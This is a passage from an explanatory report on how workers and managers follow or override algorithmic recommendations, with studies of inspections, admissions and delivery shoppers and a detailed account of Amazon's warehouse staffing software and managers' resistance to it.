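Inspectors most often explained their choices by saying that the lists ignored travel distance, but one of the algorithms' choices was often closer to them than the restaurant they visited next. Glaeser and colleagues also found little evidence that inspectors did better at reaching overdue, popular or especially dangerous restaurants. The inspectors may have relied on rules of thumb. The restaurants they chose had been open for an average of 7.3 years, compared with 1.7 years for the sophisticated algorithm's choices and 3.2 for the simple one's.

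Dislike of algorithms probably doesn't explain this, since the city hadn't mentioned algorithms and inspectors reportedly welcomed the use of data. Boston experimented with this kind of targeting for a few more years, then went back to its old system. All 29 inspection departments interviewed for the 2022 draft, including those that used algorithms, left the final choice to inspectors.

### When a score agrees with decisions but doesn't change them

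People may also agree with software without being influenced by it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university in 2022. Admissions officers saw each application with a score from 1 to 10 based on its predicted chance of admission.

The researchers built two models the same way, but trained one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 73% of applicants, and the average gap across all applicants was 1.5 points. For each application, they randomly chose which model's score to show.

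Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, the admission rate was about 4.4% when the higher score was shown and 4.0% otherwise. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The experiment can't rule out a moderate effect, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.2 percentage points to a rise of 1.1, which would increase these applicants' chances by about a quarter.

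Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, but this pattern alone does not show that officers were following the software. The models had learned from the university's past decisions, so scores and decisions would tend to agree even if nobody read the scores.

Officers saw only one score, with no range and no warning that another model gave a different one, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond when they are told how uncertain a score is. Showing both scores might have helped officers spot the applicants who needed a closer look, since the models' scores differed most for applicants in the middle of the range. It would have done little for officers who were already ignoring the score.

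There is also no agreed measure of a correct admission, so Lee and colleagues can't say whether officers would have chosen better by relying more on the scores. The university meant the scores to help officers decide where to look first, and the scores could do that without changing who got in.

### Experience with the job and with the tool

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, made its shoppers' work easier by giving them AI directions around the store and to each product. It tested the directions in a randomised trial with nearly 6,000 shoppers in about 160 stores. INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026) reports that shoppers who received them picked items 3.29% faster, were 3.16% more productive and had a 3.83% lower refund rate. They also did 32.5% more shopping across different stores, perhaps because directions help most in an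 unfamiliar store.

Less experienced shoppers relied on the AI more, but this didn't consistently lead to better results. Experienced shoppers were better at combining its advice with their own judgement, especially on complicated orders and when they were busy. In the age-guessing experiment, by contrast, people with less ability gained most.

Benjamin Knight, a co-author who works for Instacart's parent company, argues that experience teaches people when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but the trial didn't randomly assign experience, so it doesn't show that training newcomers would give them the same benefit. The same limitation applies to calibration in the age-guessing experiment.

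Experience with a tool can also change how people use it, as with the hospital radiologists who came to reject fewer of an AI's findings. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

Long field experiments separate the effect of first using a tool from the effect of getting used to it. Suppose workers make the right decision 70% of the time without a tool, 76% when they first use it and 72% after six months. They gain 6 percentage points at first and then lose 4, perhaps because they have stopped checking. If the company withdraws the tool and they get only 67% right, they have also lost some of their skill. A two-week trial would have found only the 6-point gain.

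Another problem with randomly assigning cases instead of people is that the same person may work under both conditions, as packers at Alibaba may have done with the old and new instructions. If the new instructions made packers trust the software more, they may have switched boxes less often under the old ones too, and the comparison would understate their benefit. Wang and Baiocchi recommend assigning people to have the tool throughout, never have it, or start or stop using it at different times.

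### Which changes improved results

| Study | What changed | Adherence | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Packing instructions allowed for packers' likely choices | Switches to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8% | Packing time fell by 4.5% on targeted packages |
| Kawaguchi | Algorithm started from workers' own forecasts | Slightly higher | No overall rise in revenue |
| Bastani and colleagues | One learned tip, in a game | Varied | Better performance |
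| Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca | Revenue score on screen | No clear change | No separate estimate |
| Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca | Last year's score added | Up 9.5 points in franchise countries | Revenue score rose over three years, cause unclear |
| Glaeser and colleagues | Algorithms' choices added to inspectors' lists | About half the rate for inspectors' own choices | Perhaps half of the possible gain |
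| Lee and colleagues | Higher or lower score shown | No clear effect on decisions | No agreed measure |
| INFORMS | AI directions for shoppers | Higher among the less experienced | Productivity rose by 3.16% |

Only the changes at Alibaba and Instacart clearly improved results in a randomised workplace trial. Both saved time for the workers following the advice. Alibaba's packers spent less time on each targeted package, and Instacart's shoppers found products faster. Zara's comparison with last year's score and Kawaguchi's use of workers' forecasts raised adherence, but neither has been clearly linked to higher revenue.

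In Tokyo and Boston, the organisations stood to gain from the recommendations, but the staff who carried them out had to do extra work or give up their own plans. Those projects may also have achieved less because the work and staff were different. Still, a company whose staff ignore good advice should find out how much time the advice takes to follow before it spends more on improving its accuracy. In Boston, adding Yelp data and a more complex model brought no detectable improvement, while inspectors left about 70% of the algorithms' choices unvisited.

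## Accounts from inside organisations

Records and experiments show what people did with a recommendation, but seldom why. Interviews, workplace observation and leaked documents can reveal the reasons, as well as workarounds missing from the official data and arguments over who should decide. They are much worse at showing how common these things are. In June and July 2026, Business Insider used internal documents and messages to report an unusually detailed case, a dispute over staffing software in Amazon's warehouses.

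### What the software recommends

Amazon's warehouse managers once used Excel and instinct to decide how many people each station needed, according to BloombergQuint. From about 2014, the company flew the people who kept those spreadsheets to Seattle, where engineers turned their methods into a program called AutoFlow. Early on, the program recommended putting half an employee at one station and half at another.

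The 2026 dispute concerns newer tools. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the July report, lists three: DOPLERS, which calculates staffing plans; Full Facility Load Balancing, which recommends moving workers between areas; and Right Link Station, which automatically records when support staff sign in. The load-balancing tool runs in warehouses that use robots. AI Brief's *Amazon tests AI system for moving warehouse workers in real time* (2026) explains that it forecasts package volumes and recalculates staffing needs about every three minutes. At that rate, it could recommend a move to a manager about 200 times in a ten-hour shift.

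Amazon's planning documents projected that the tool could save nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. That is about $28 an hour, so the dollar figure is probably the hours multiplied by a labour cost, not separate evidence of a gain. Amazon says both numbers are inaccurate and came from hypothetical models, not real productivity, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). Moving an idle worker saves money only if the worker does something useful in the new place, or if Amazon then schedules fewer hours.

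### Workarounds and the off switch

Some managers ignored the recommendations. Others asked engineers to turn off the automatic controls, or wanted each site's leader to be able to. Amazon's documents also describe warehouses that assigned more people than the plan allowed, exploited loopholes and "hid" hours by editing time records.

Amazon tested enforcement, in which the system restricted managers' choices instead of only advising them. Soon after the first test, one manager asked for enforcement to be switched off immediately and promised to explain later. A product manager agreed within minutes to disable it for the time being.

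Hidden hours do more damage than an open override because they corrupt the data. Suppose packing 4,600 parcels an hour takes 46 people, but a manager records six of them as working elsewhere. The records then show 40 people packing 115 parcels each, when the true figure is 100. Software that learns from these records will recommend 40 people the next time 4,600 parcels are due. The manager will still need 46 and have even more reason to hide the other six. It is unclear from the reports whether this happened at Amazon, but a company that measures only open overrides could miss it.

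### What the managers complained about

According to HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, managers said the software overreacted to brief slowdowns. It recommended removing staff when package volume dipped, although the work could return a few minutes later.

This complaint could be right even if the forecasts were good. Suppose a jam leaves five packers idle for six minutes, and it takes four minutes to walk to another area and start work. If they move, each does two minutes of useful work there before the jam clears, then loses four minutes of packing on the way back. Together, the five lose ten minutes of work compared with standing still. With these numbers, moving is worthwhile only if the jam lasts more than eight minutes. A program that ignores the time lost in moving will make bad recommendations from accurate forecasts, and frequent recalculation gives it more chances to do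 so. Engineers could fix that without giving managers more discretion.

Another complaint was that the software treated workers as interchangeable. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes one manager who asked whether the software understood that Henry, who was six foot three and weighed 250 pounds, was far better at "chasing" than Henrietta, who was 67, under five feet tall and weighed less than 100 pounds. If the software uses the same speed for everyone, a manager who knows how workers differ has information it lacks. But height, weight and age are crude evidence of speed. Records of each person's actual performance would be better, and fairer to fast workers who are small or older.

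Other managers complained that the software pulled people away from urgent work, stopped managers from reassigning idle staff, and left workers unable to take new tasks while different systems synchronised. One said that automatic staffing changes caused packages to circulate around the building instead of going through the first time, and wanted the system turned off until Amazon fixed it. Some of these problems come from how the software carries out a plan. Overriding the software to get an idle person working again doesn't show whether the manager can forecast better than it can.

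BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* attributes the resistance mainly to distrust. That fits some of the messages, but managers also wanted to keep extra people to protect productivity in their own areas, and they could want that even if they trusted the forecast. Suppose five workers would handle 300 more parcels an hour in an overloaded area but only 100 more where they are. If they stay, the warehouse handles 200 fewer parcels an hour, but their current manager's area looks better. Since better forecasts won't change that manager's mind, it might help to judge managers on the whole building's results.

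Nor do the messages prove algorithm aversion, since no published result from the pilot shows that the software did better than the managers.

### Amazon's reply

Amazon told Business Insider that the central premise of the July report was wrong. It said it was testing the technology at a small number of American sites, and that the software gave managers better information but they still made the final staffing decisions. It also said that the problems described were neither widespread nor continuing, that some of the quoted statements came from an early planning document, and that the messages came from a channel a handful of managers used to give feedback on the pilot.

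Amazon also said that the current software differs substantially from the early test versions and that it would make adjustments before deciding whether to expand, according to UNIAN's *Менеджеры Amazon умоляли Безоса отключить ИИ на складах компании*. The company considered it too early to draw broad conclusions.

Much of this is reasonable. Managers who were happy with the software had less reason to write in a channel set up to collect problems, so the leaked messages can't show what share of managers objected. The quick decision to switch off enforcement also fits Amazon's claim that it was listening to its staff.

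The test fits less well with the claim that managers always had the final say, since at least one of them briefly had to ask someone else to restore it. Amazon's plans went further than the test, with gradually tighter limits on departures from the software's advice and fewer manual interventions as a measure of success. The plans also included the line "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." These documents record what planners intended in one phase of the project, and Amazon may have changed its plans since. BGR's summary describes stricter controls as a plan and gives no results.

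Amazon has also been automating a different part of staffing. Kamnani, in *Automating Amazon ATS Labor Planning with Serverless AWS*, describes weekly planning for more than 100,000 workers a year at over 100 North American sort centres. The engineer's biography on the same Amazon page gives the goal as "hands-off-the-wheel" planning. This platform is separate from the pilot, so it doesn't contradict what Amazon said about the pilot's size, but it shows that Amazon aims to reduce human involvement in more than one project.

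### Can anyone judge advice that nobody follows?

Amazon's documents give two arguments for enforcing an algorithm's decisions. The first is that manual changes and old habits weaken even the best models. The second is that nobody can meaningfully measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions.

This claim is mostly wrong when applied to forecasts. If the software predicts that 50,000 parcels will reach the building tonight, Amazon can check the prediction by counting them, whether or not a manager moves any workers. The exception is work that depends on earlier staffing. The number of items reaching the packers depends on how many people are picking, so a manager who keeps extra pickers can make a good packing forecast look bad.

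The argument is much stronger for recommendations. Suppose the software recommends 40 packers, the manager keeps 46, and every parcel leaves on time. Forty might have been enough, or the other six might have prevented a backlog. Nobody can tell which from that shift, just as a doctor who orders no biopsy never learns whether the machine was right. Looking only at the recommendations managers followed doesn't solve the problem, because managers may follow the software on easy shifts and override it on hard ones.

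Half-followed plans, which did so badly in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, are also hard to evaluate. If a manager moves five people from packing to unloading but refuses to move them back when the goods reach the packing stations, the resulting backlog is not a fair test of the plan.

So Amazon does need to carry out some of the recommendations that managers would have rejected. But if it enforces all of them everywhere, it can no longer compare the results with what the managers would have achieved. Comparing results before and after enforcement doesn't replace that comparison. In this invented example, the figures are parcels handled per hour of labour.

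| Warehouses | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement introduced | 100 | 104 |
| No enforcement | 100 | 106 |

A company that looked only at the top row would report a 4% improvement. If it had chosen the warehouses at random, the bottom row would be evidence that enforcement had reduced productivity, while something else, such as better robots or a busier season, had raised it at every warehouse.

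The number of manual interventions is even less informative, because it falls automatically once the software blocks them, even if parcels are going round in circles. Hours saved are a better measure, but only when reported alongside late parcels, backlogs and injuries.

A fair test would probably have to compare whole warehouses, or periods of several days within one warehouse. Randomly blocking single moves, as Zalando did with discounts, would work badly here because taking a worker from one area changes the results in another, and backlogs pass from one shift to the next. Amazon was planning to extend the tools to dozens of sites, so it could choose at random which sites got enforcement first and compare them with the rest. Some sites could receive advice without enforcement, to show whether managers' overrides help, and others could work without the tool, to show whether the advice helps.

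The analysis would also have to include the shifts on which somebody turned enforcement off. Suppose a warehouse averages 105 parcels per labour hour on eight enforced shifts, but two other shifts go so badly that the manager has the system disabled, and those shifts average 80. The average for all ten is 100. Leaving out the two bad shifts would raise the average to 105 and hide the software's worst failures.

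Even a well-run trial would show only which arrangement does better on the outcomes Amazon measures. The results could also be mixed, as they were in the car-parts and Zalando experiments. Enforcement might help in ordinary conditions but do harm during breakdowns.

### Overrides that are not forecasting errors

People sometimes override a recommendation they believe is correct because they have a goal the software isn't designed to meet. A long-term study of logistics experts using an AI planning system found that the experts overrode technically correct plans for the sake of staff. Long experience with the system wouldn't stop these overrides, because the experts weren't misjudging the quality of its plans.

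In an invented example, a delivery depot's cheapest weekly plan gives one driver five late finishes in a row. Each week the planner shares them out among the drivers, which adds €100 to costs. Scored on those costs alone, the planner makes the plan worse, by €5,200 a year. But if the fairer roster prevents one resignation a year, and replacing a driver costs €8,000, the depot saves money. In that case, the software's plan looked cheapest only because its calculation left out the cost of replacing drivers. The depot could add a limit on consecutive late finishes to the software, and the planner would no longer need to intervene.

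If nobody would have resigned, the fairer roster really does cost €5,200. The company may still want it, as it may want safer or more pleasant work, but that is a decision about what to value, and the company can't make it by collecting more data on deliveries. A good motive doesn't make every such override acceptable either, since a planner could also give the best shifts to friends and claim to be looking after staff.

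In a study of craftwork, workers overruled forecasts partly because they relied on sensory knowledge and partly because they had motives that weren't economic. Sensory knowledge is a form of private information. A potter who can feel that a batch of clay is too wet may correctly expect more cracked bowls than the software predicts, and this can be checked after firing. Unlike the football match in the earlier examples, this knowledge may be hard to put into words or enter in a database, so a rule that allows overrides only for a stated fact could exclude some of the best overrides.

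A potter may accept a sales forecast and still keep making a slow-selling bowl because it belongs to the workshop's tradition. If the software predicts ten sales, the potter may agree and the workshop may still make 30. It would be wrong to record that as a forecast error of 20. The logistics experts made their overrides for other people's benefit, while a craft worker may be defending the work itself. Studies like these can show that such motives exist, but not how many of a particular company's overrides come from them.

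A company could begin to find out by asking managers for their forecast and their decision separately. If a manager predicts 120 meals and the software predicts 100, sales can show which was closer, provided the shelf doesn't run empty. If both predict 100 and the manager orders 120, they disagree about how much an empty shelf matters, or who gets the blame for it. Amazon could ask the same of a manager who keeps 46 packers. If the manager thinks 40 would miss the evening's trucks, a trial could test that prediction. If the manager agrees that 40 is enough but wants six in reserve, someone responsible for the whole warehouse has to decide whether the extra six are worth paying for.
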